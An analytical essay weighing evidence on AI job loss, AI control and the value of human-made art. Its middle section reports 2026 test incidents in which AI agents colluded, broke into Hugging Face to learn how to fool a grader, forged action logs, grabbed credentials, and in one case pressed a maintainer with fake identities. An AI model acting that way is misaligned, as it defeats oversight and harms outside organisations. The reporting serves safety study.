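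However, these figures are a poor measure of replacement. They count announced cuts, some of which may be years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. A company with weak sales may attribute its cuts to AI because that sounds better to investors, while another may hide AI's role to avoid upsetting its staff. The figures also leave out vacancies that companies decide not to fill.

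Official employment figures show little sign of mass replacement. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) also reports that new claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years.

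Low unemployment is less reassuring than it used to be. Retirements and tighter immigration rules have reduced the number of people looking for work, so the US can lose jobs without its unemployment rate rising. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November alone, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Dips By 6,000 Jobs In November* (2026).

AI is also creating jobs for the people who build data centres. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because of the data-centre boom, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Many of these jobs depend on companies continuing to build. While they do, the gains can hide a loss of office work in monthly payroll totals.

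Average hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to October, so pay was buying slightly less. This does not by itself show a wage collapse, because the war in Iran had raised fuel prices, and a temporary rise in prices can reduce what pay buys even if machines replace no workers.

### Why more output need not mean fewer jobs

AI has had some of its largest effects on output in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. At one firm, He and colleagues found that developers submitted twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program).

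An example shows how such a large gain can shrink. Suppose a new feature takes a team ten days, four to write the code and six to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, a 180 per cent increase, the four days become about 1.4 and the whole feature takes 7.4. The team can then finish about 35 per cent more features. Making the coding instantaneous would raise that to 67 per cent, because the other six days would remain.

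The effect on jobs depends on how many features customers want. If they buy 35 per cent more, the firm needs the same number of people, but if demand stays the same, it needs about a quarter fewer. A researcher who measured only lines of code would badly overestimate how many developers the firm could do without, and one who measured only employment could miss how much their work had changed.

If AI also learns to review and test code, the gap between activity and releases could close quickly, and those tasks would no longer protect developers' jobs as they do now.

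### Illustrators, translators and other creative workers

Software can now produce pictures, translations, voices and songs on request, so people who sell these things have reason to expect to lose work early. Ordinary job statistics are badly suited to detecting such losses because many illustrators, translators, voice actors and musicians are self-employed. The ADP study covers full-time employees, the Danish records cover people with an employer, and Challenger counts job cuts that employers announce.

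Suppose an illustrator sold 40 book covers at $500 each in 2022 and sells 25 at $300 each in 2026. Her income from covers has fallen from $20,000 to $7,500. But nobody has laid her off, and she still counts as an employed illustrator in a survey of who worked last week.

Creative workers with employers are better documented. Humlum and Vestergaard included journalists and marketing professionals in their survey and found no significant effect on earnings or hours for either group by the end of 2024. American media companies announced 6,305 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 63 per cent fewer than a year earlier, although cuts at news organisations rose by 9 per cent to 2,450. These findings are not good evidence about freelancers, because a magazine can stop commissioning drawings without dismissing anybody. Freelancers could lose most of their work while staff numbers hardly changed.

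Invoices, orders on freelance websites and self-employed people's tax returns would be more useful, especially if researchers tracked the number of commissions separately from the price. An illustrator might lose some customers but still charge the rest her old price. Or she might get as many commissions as before but have to charge less, in which case cheap AI may be limiting her pay. Researchers would need the typical musician's income as well as the total for all musicians, because a few stars could earn more while most earned less.

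### Why today's figures say little about a wage collapse

The argument that wages will collapse is about machines that can do whole jobs cheaply and workers who have no better jobs to move to. Most of the evidence so far concerns tools that did part of a job for part of the day. Even at Danish workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, only 28 per cent of workers used one daily in late 2024, compared with about 7 per cent where employers did none of this.

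Both sides should expect stable wages at this stage. In the example based on Korinek and Suh's model, wages rose until machines did about 70 per cent of tasks and then fell steeply. Someone who thinks wages will never collapse and someone who expects them to collapse when machines do 90 per cent of tasks would make nearly the same prediction for an economy where machines do 20 per cent. So we can't tell from the good figures or the gap for young workers whether wages will eventually collapse.

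The evidence counts against the claim that AI has already destroyed jobs across the economy. It will become more informative as firms use AI more. If most companies were running AI agents all day and pay still held up in the most exposed occupations, a collapse soon afterwards would be much less plausible.

### What would settle the question

To measure how much of the decline in junior hiring is due to AI, researchers need to know which workplaces use it, what they use it for, and how many of their staff work from home. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026) calls for detailed data of this kind. Remote work would be the better explanation if junior hiring recovered after employers brought their trainees back to the office. Continued job losses among bank tellers and receptionists who had never worked from home would be better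 explained by AI.

A falling labour share would be a warning about wages in general, although Autor and Kausik found that pay can rise while the share falls. A better test is what happens to people after machines take over their whole job.

Suppose software takes over every call to a country's phone companies, and economists track the workers it replaces. If most of them earn as much in other work three years later, the economy has absorbed the change, as it often has before. If they earn much less, automation has hurt them, but wages elsewhere may still be safe. The wage-collapse argument would be much stronger if pay also fell in the shops, offices and care homes where they looked for work, and kept falling as machines took over more jobs.

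## Whether AI systems act against the people who run them

Economists can track employment through payroll records that cover millions of people. There is less evidence about whether people can keep control of AI systems, and most of it comes from tests that companies and governments run on AI agents. In the summer of 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked real organisations, although nobody had told them to. How far this supports the fear of a takeover depends on why they did it and how hard they were to stop.

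### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. It left out some of the safeguards that its public models have because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

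Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified weakness cannot be exploited in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers and copied some private data.

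Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need Hugging Face to find the flags. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automatic grader would check how they had obtained the flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated and passed without the break-in.

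METR inferred these motives from the agents' written reasoning, and words like "believed" and "wanted" here describe what the agents wrote. METR used an AI model to sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven were interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in getting hold of passwords or shared computer systems, and 21 in helping other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

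Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access to his data. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

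The agents also cooperated in ways nobody had asked for. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that were nearly out of time to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest.

At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small forgeries. METR found that the forgeries were meant to deceive the grader, and saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. But investigators read the same transcripts, so a forgery meant for the grader could also mislead them.

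METR's inquiry had limits. OpenAI set its dates and could remove confidential details, although METR says the report notes any other important removals. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Some of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

### Why it happened and how it ended

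OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes four patterns of misaligned behaviour. The models cheated, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from other training in which agents were supposed to work together.

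The fourth pattern is that an agent's scruples could be weak. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to outside systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed as if that were permission.

People found and ended the break-in, but they were slow. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A team at OpenAI had noticed the messaging and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security problem in early July did not understand its significance.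 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Luck also helped contain the attack. Most of the agents that coordinated it stopped running early on 12 July, before Hugging Face had shut any agents out, and METR could not find out why. OpenAI was monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August, when the company knew what to look for, would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in.

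### Anthropic's and the British government's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that six runs were involved and that it had told Claude in every case that the setting was a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with the testing firm Irregular had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

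Anthropic later searched far more widely and found a fourth incident, also in a test that an outside partner had built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model attacked a company's website in four runs, and another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

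In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left instructions that later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, about three days after the behaviour began. AISI found no resulting harm.

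### Were these just badly run tests?

Models in a hacking test are told to break into computers, so it is hardly surprising that some did. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The developers had switched off safeguards, some of the tasks had no solution, and AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. The Next Web blames Anthropic's incidents on how companies outsource tests, and doesn't think the models failed independently. On this view, the remedy is better engineering, and talk of rogue machines is a distraction.

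How well this explains an incident depends on what the agents had been told.

| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden, but agents got around the barrier | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the instructions said | Use only the specified weakness | This is a simulation with no internet | Nothing about what was off limits online |
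| Whether agents knew they were going too far | Many wrote that they did | They had been told nothing was real | Unclear |
| Who stopped or found it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a later review | A maintainer and AISI's staff |

The sceptical reading is most convincing for Anthropic's cases, which are poor evidence of misalignment. An agent is following its instructions if it attacks a website because its developers have told it the website is fake, and the incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 runs.

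This explanation works much less well for OpenAI's case. A faulty barrier explains how the agents got out, but not why they went on after writing that the attack was outside their task. AISI's case falls in between. Its agents had no explicit limits, and a mistake in some of the prompts led them to think the challenge had no legitimate solution. But in other runs an agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

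Ordinary safeguards help. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its public chatbot uses, and found that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. That may still leave many attempts. As a hypothetical example, if one agent in 50 tried to break out with the safeguards off and one in 5,000 with them on, a company that set its agents a million such tasks would still see 200 attempts.

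Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were behind it, and AISI has no model to sell. Both facts count against the idea that this was a publicity stunt, though a company may like its product to look powerful. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions that some commentators suspected a stunt.

### What the incidents mean for the takeover argument

The argument that AI might take control starts from the claim that training can produce goals nobody intended. The incidents support this claim well. OpenAI wanted its models to solve hacking problems in the specified way, but they tried to look as if they had done so. The willingness to help other agents is more surprising, because an agent that cared only about its own score would not have given it up to help unfamiliar agents. Still, the large projects METR describes were all attempts to pass a test, and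 nothing in them resembles a lasting ambition to rule anyone.

The next claim is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. Agents did gain power on a small scale by collecting passwords, computing power and administrator rights, often only in the vague hope that somebody would find these useful. They made no obvious attempts to avoid being switched off, and some agreed to experiments that would end their own runs.

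This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theory predicts that a system will protect its goal, and it needs to survive only if nobody else will pursue that goal. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. Agents that can hand over their work in this way have less need to resist being switched off individually.

The agents found previously unknown security flaws and used them to break into a well-known technology company. Together they did some things that METR thinks a single agent of the same quality could not have done, even if it ran for a long time. But they were also badly mistaken about the grader, got in one another's way and never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, one of the remaining agents thought the error message meant that the server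 was overloaded, and decided to wait.

People regained control each time, so the incidents don't support the claim that a takeover would be permanent. The damage was also far below the trillion-dollar threshold in Carlsmith's premise. But the incidents do show that people can overlook early signs for weeks, as OpenAI did.

Garfinkel and LeCun could argue that gradual progress should work this way, with weaker systems failing visibly and engineers correcting them. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible. In September, however, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is evidence that the problem persists, but also that a company can find it before release and hold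 a model back.

### What has changed since February

In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control. They think escape would require the ability, the tendency and the opportunity, and the evidence for the tendency has changed most. AISI writes that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. There is also new evidence of ability, since hundreds of agents have carried out a joint attack over several days. People gave the agents the opportunity by connecting them to the internet or to systems with flaws, and people can reduce that opportunity.

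Bengio and colleagues' conclusion still seems right, but the evidence supports it less clearly than it did in February. No agent in these incidents is known to have kept running after people decided to stop it, and METR found no sustained effort to mislead human investigators. However, METR looked only at events up to 13 July, so its findings don't cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

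### What would settle the question

METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine this after such incidents, and to establish which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy removes the cause. To test for worse behaviour, researchers could give agents an impossible task in a sealed copy of a company's network, provide increasingly harmful ways to cheat, and record where the agents stop.

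It is harder to tell whether training has fixed a model or taught it to avoid detection. Suppose OpenAI trains a model to give up on impossible hacking tasks. The sceptics' view that these were engineering faults becomes much more plausible if the model also gives up on an impossible accounting task that was never part of its training, whether or not it can tell it is being watched. If it gives up only in the kinds of test it has seen before, the training has probably hidden the problem.

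Records from ordinary use would also help, because nearly all the evidence so far comes from hacking tests with safeguards removed. If companies published how often their agents exceed their instructions in everyday work, and the rate stayed close to zero as the agents grew more capable, there would be less reason to fear a takeover. There would be much more reason to fear one if agents began to deceive investigators, or continued a project after the investigators had ordered it to stop.

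## Whether human-made work keeps its value when machines can match it

Part of the fear about meaning is easier to test than the fear about control. Researchers can show two groups of people the same poem and name a different author to each, whereas nobody can rerun the break-in at Hugging Face with one detail changed. If Ted Chiang is right that a machine can't mean anything by a song, human songs keep a special value only while audiences care about that and can find out which songs people made.

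### Can audiences tell?

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT 3.5 for five imitations of each poet. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling the human poems from the imitations. In a second experiment, people liked the AI poems more. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of 230 people in that experiment who rated ten of the poems and then guessed whether a human or AI had written each one. They guessed right 47.3 per cent of the time, and on average rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 and the human ones 4.18.

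The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the AI poems were terrible. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he points out that nearly all of them have four-line stanzas and simple rhymes, so a rule based on verse form alone correctly classifies about 88 per cent of the poems as human or AI. One of the "imitations" of Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. About 90 per cent of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and Davis thinks they would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind. The result may therefore reflect people's expectations of machine writing more than the quality of the poems. However, participants with more experience of poetry did no better than the rest.

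People do a little better with pictures. In late 2024 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog, 26 of them by AI, and asked readers which were human-made. Chen and colleagues found that the 11,123 people who took the test were right 60.6 per cent of the time, and self-described art experts 66.9 per cent. Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as deformed hands, so the test was harder than spotting a careless fake online.

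Whether readers prefer human or AI prose depends heavily on how the AI is prepared. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Readers chose between a human passage and an AI one without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers judged the AI passage better written 50 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

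Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. Even the readers with writing degrees now chose the AI passage as better written 58 per cent of the time, and general readers did so 70 per cent of the time. An AI-text detector had caught 97 per cent of the earlier passages but only 3 per cent of these. The task suited the AI, since the extra training taught it to imitate authors such as Atwood, while novelists normally write in their own style. Readers also can't judge from a 450-word passage whether a plot holds together.

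The most frequently quoted figure about music is less informative than it looks. In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos played two AI tracks and one human track to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97 per cent could not tell the difference, according to TRT World's *Humans no longer able to distinguish AI-generated music from human-made tracks*. Participants had to say which of the three tracks were by AI, according to Superinteressante's *Você consegue distinguir uma música real de uma criada por IA?*. If success meant getting all three right, the 3 per cent success rate is much worse than the one in eight expected from tossing a coin for each track. Perhaps listeners mistook the AI tracks for human ones, as many readers did with the poems, or perhaps many answered that they didn't know. The streaming service Deezer, which commissioned the survey, also sells software for detecting AI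 music, so it benefits if people think they can't detect it themselves.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test with 308 listeners. Each pair of songs had one that people had made with the music generator Suno and one by independent human musicians. When the pairing was random, listeners who picked one of the two as the AI song were right 53 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs sounded alike, they were right 66 per cent of the time. Listeners who had played an instrument for over ten years did better than beginners. But in 43 per cent of all answers, listeners didn't pick one song and said that both were by AI, neither was, or they couldn't tell. Recognising an AI song is probably harder still in daily life, because a playlist doesn't come with a matching human song for comparison.

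People who can't tell who made a work tend to assume a human did if they like it. Chen and colleagues analysed Alexander's test and found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and four-fifths of those who did thought a human had made it.

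### Do they care who made it?

Porter and Machery also told some readers that each poem was by a named poet and others that it was by an AI program. The first group rated the same poems 0.81 points higher on the seven-point scale. That difference probably overstates how much readers value human authorship, because the label also named a well-known poet. Reputation influenced readers long before anyone could credit a poem to a machine. Davis recalls a 1920s experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students poems without the authors' names. Several students praised bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes, and one reacted only with disgust to a sonnet by John Donne.

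Readers who didn't know who wrote the poems preferred the AI poems by 1.12 points, more than the 0.81 points that a poet's name added. In this set of poems, a typical reader might therefore have enjoyed a poem labeled as AI-written at least as much as a human one.

Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people to judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the labels swapped. People favoured whichever passage they believed a human had written. They also changed their standards to fit the label, so the same feature could count in a passage's favour under one label and against it under the other. Thirteen AI models showed the same preference, more strongly than people did.

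Chen and colleagues cite similar results for paintings and music. In one study, people gave lower ratings to works they thought AI had made, even though they said they couldn't tell them from human ones. In another, people rated a picture, learned that AI had made it, and then lowered their rating.

However, a rating costs nothing, and there is much less evidence about what people will pay. Simpson reports in *Daily deliveries keep increasing* that *Celebrate Me*, a song made with Suno and released under the name IngaRose, reached number one on the American iTunes chart in April 2026. Some people therefore bought it, but we don't know how many, since few people still buy downloads, or whether they knew how it was made.

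A record label signed the AI singer Xania Monet for $3 million, according to Superinteressante. Her creator, the poet Talisha Jones, says the lyrics are 90 per cent real and draw on Jones's own life. Monet's success is therefore weak evidence that listeners don't care whether anyone meant a song, because Jones may have meant the words.

Machine writing can be far cheaper than human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the typical cost of the extra training and 100,000 words of raw text at $81, about 0.3 per cent of what their human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length, which implies a human price of roughly $27,000. If a novel sells 2,000 copies, the writing costs $13.50 a copy when a person does it and 4 cents when a machine does. These figures leave out the work of turning raw text into a publishable book, but they suggest that a slightly higher rating won't keep a novelist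 in business unless enough readers will also pay several dollars more for a human author.

When Ipsos repeated its survey in 2026, 80 per cent of respondents wanted labels on AI music, according to Wendel (2026) in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. Among people who use streaming services, 41 per cent would like to filter out fully AI-generated songs. According to Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music in*, 43 per cent say they would skip such a song without listening to it.

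Many of them still seem to save AI songs without knowing it. In the same survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. When Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had just joined from other services, it found at least one such track in 57 per cent of them. The two figures describe different groups, and one track in a library of thousands is enough to count.

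In The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand for*, Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says listeners replay AI songs they like as they would any other, but feel "much less attachment to AI artists". He gives no figures. If he is right, human musicians may keep their advantage in concerts and fan clubs, where attachment matters most, but lose it in background music, where few listeners check who the artist is.

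### Is machine output crowding out human work?

AI already supplies a large part of new music, but people rarely listen to it. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. At Apple Music, more than a third of new tracks are fully AI-generated, but they get less than 0.5 per cent of listening, according to Oliver Schusser, the executive in charge, quoted in iPhoneAddict's *Apple Music est submergé par les morceaux IA, mais l’audience est quasi*. Spotify doesn't publish a share for AI music.

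Up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across the whole catalogue, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). Typically, a fraudster uploads thousands of songs and has bots play them to collect royalties. If 85 per cent is typical, human listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams, which is in line with Apple's figure.

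But this doesn't show that listeners have rejected AI music. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new* explains that Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so most users never come across them there. Most new songs by unknown human musicians also find few listeners, and it would be fairer to compare AI tracks with those than with a catalogue that includes the Beatles. The counts also leave out songs that musicians make with some help from AI, which Lanternier says are harder to detect.

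Deezer's figures also allow a rough check on whether people have stopped releasing music. The fourth column is total uploads minus AI tracks.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 18,000 | 18% | 82,000 | Simpson |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | CelebrityAccess |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | The Decoder |

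The number of other tracks rose slightly while AI uploads quadrupled. Some of these tracks may be old recordings, and others may contain AI that Deezer's software missed, so the number of new human songs could still have fallen. But the figures don't show musicians giving up in large numbers.

Streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool, so fraud with AI-generated songs can hurt musicians even if nobody hears the songs. A man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with AI-generated songs and bots, according to The Decoder. Deezer withholds royalties for the fake streams it detects, and Bandcamp has banned AI music altogether.

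### Is everything becoming more alike?

Machines might also make human work less varied without reducing the amount of it. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better on average, but those stories were more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it left readers with less variety.

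Davis noticed a similar sameness in Porter and Machery's poems, which ChatGPT wrote by itself. The ten poets it imitated lived across six centuries and wrote in many forms, but ChatGPT put 42 of its 49 original poems into four-line stanzas. All five of its imitations of T. S. Eliot mention a city.

Better training can get rid of some of these habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that training on an author's complete works removed many of the clichés that readers with writing degrees disliked. But each of their models learned to write like one existing author, so a publisher who relied on such models could keep bringing out new pages in the style of Atwood and Han without discovering any original writers.

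### Chess and Go after the machines won

Board-game players have had longer than most artists to adjust to machines that outperform them. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, and the next year it beat the world's top player, Ke Jie. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an AI nobody could defeat. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie as saying after his defeat that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". He nevertheless kept competing.

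Professional Go players got better after a free program similar to AlphaGo came out in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of professionals' moves had hardly changed before then, but rose by about two percentage points in less than two years afterwards, with young players improving the most. To check whether the program was responsible, Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to it with players who couldn't use it because they were serving in the South Korean army. Only those with access improved significantly.

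It is less clear whether Go became more varied. Shin and colleagues found that players tried more new moves after 2017 and that these moves were associated with better play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites this work as evidence that players learned to reason better and did not just copy. But *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that researchers who replayed 300 years of games found that people have chosen the same moves as the AI much more often since 2017. Both could be true, because a move that no human had played before counts as new even if hundreds of players are learning it from the same program.

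People also still want to play. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, 25 years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Many of these accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in a lot of beginners. But people clearly didn't give up chess because machines were better at it. Lee's retirement is consistent with this, because players can no longer hope to be the best of all but can still try to beat other people.

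### Why a novel is not a chess match

Chess players are protected by a rule against consulting a computer during a game, and spectators at a tournament can see who moves the pieces. Novelists have no such rule, so a novelist can publish a machine's chapters under her own name, and readers may never find out. A *Rolling Stone* investigation cited by The Decoder found that leading music producers use AI but keep silent because they fear a backlash. Mikey Shulman, the head of the AI music company Suno, compared his product to the weight-loss drug Ozempic, as something everyone uses and nobody talks about.

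The Velvet Sundown became popular on Spotify in June 2025 but didn't admit until July that it was an AI project, according to TRT World. Its best-known song has had more than three million streams. Human chess tournaments, by contrast, have referees who can keep programs out.

Machines also compete with artists in a way that they don't compete with chess players. Two people who want to play chess with each other can do so however strong computers are. But a songwriter needs listeners, who can't hear the songwriter's work while they're playing a machine's. People watch a human chess final because the players are human, while someone who wants quiet music to work to may not care who made it.

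Artists may not improve the way Go players did, either. A Go program can show a player that a move made defeat more likely, and the player can learn from that. Nothing comparable proves that one ending to a novel is better than another. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of people learning strategies that machines discovered.

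Some kinds of art are closer to chess. A concert audience can see who is singing, and members of a choir need one another much as chess players do. For recordings and books, a reliable label could partly serve the purpose that tournament rules serve in chess. But someone would have to enforce it, which isn't possible with software that catches only 3 per cent of the best imitations.

### What would settle the question

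Deezer plans to let users remove fully AI-generated songs from search results starting in December 2026. If many use the option, that will be better evidence of a preference for human-made music than survey answers, although people who don't mind AI music may never look for the option. An experiment would provide better evidence still. A streaming service could show accurate labels to a random half of its users and compare how often the two halves replay songs, save them and buy concert tickets. A bookseller could offer accurately labeled human and AI novels at different prices. If readers would pay only 50 cents more for a human author, few novelists could live on the difference, however many people say they prefer human books.

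Researchers would need to follow published novels and songs for years to find out whether culture is becoming more uniform, since writers may tire of the same AI ideas or start to copy one another's AI-assisted work. They would need to study beginners to learn whether people will go on making things, because the Go players in these studies had already devoted years to the game when AlphaGo appeared. A ten-year-old who can get any song she likes from a machine has to decide whether to start learning the guitar. Figures on music lessons, evening classes and how soon people drop out would show what such beginners decide.

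No experiment can show whether audiences ought to care whether a person made a work. Haverals calls the preference for human labels a bias, which is the right word if only the text matters, because the text is the same under either label. But on Chiang's view, how a work came about is part of what it is, so a reader who values it more when a person wrote it isn't making a mistake. Even if labels no longer affected anybody's ratings by 2050, one critic could welcome this as the end of a prejudice, while another could say that audiences had forgotten what art was for.

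## Whether one threat brings on another, and whether one remedy would answer all three

People could stop caring whether a human or a machine wrote their songs and still keep their jobs and their control over machines. Other losses may lead to further ones more easily. Workers who are no longer needed may lose political power or their sense of purpose, and people who let machines do their thinking may stop noticing when the machines go wrong. The strength of these links affects which remedies are worth trying.

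### Rulers who don't need workers

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers and employees, and they can threaten their rulers' hold on power, by voting or revolting. If machines did all the work, most people would bring in no money. If machines also did the policing, a revolt would be hopeless.

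One objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree that they will, but doubt that anybody will have a financial reason to pay the teachers. Suppose a state spends $150,000 on a girl's schooling, and she pays $400,000 in tax over her working life. Even a finance minister who cares nothing about children has a reason to fund the school. But if a machine will do any job she could train for, she will pay almost no income tax, and the state will lose money on her schooling. A minister who cares about children might still fund it, but would have to take the money from something that brings in revenue, such as a power station for data centres.

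They named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on such resources instead of taxing its people. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its state revenue from oil. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching such figures, because the curse will have begun when rich countries depend on AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil.

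They expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and its ruler knows the oil will run out, so he has some reason to educate people for other work. AI doesn't run out, and it could do the ministries' work too.

### What happened in the oil states

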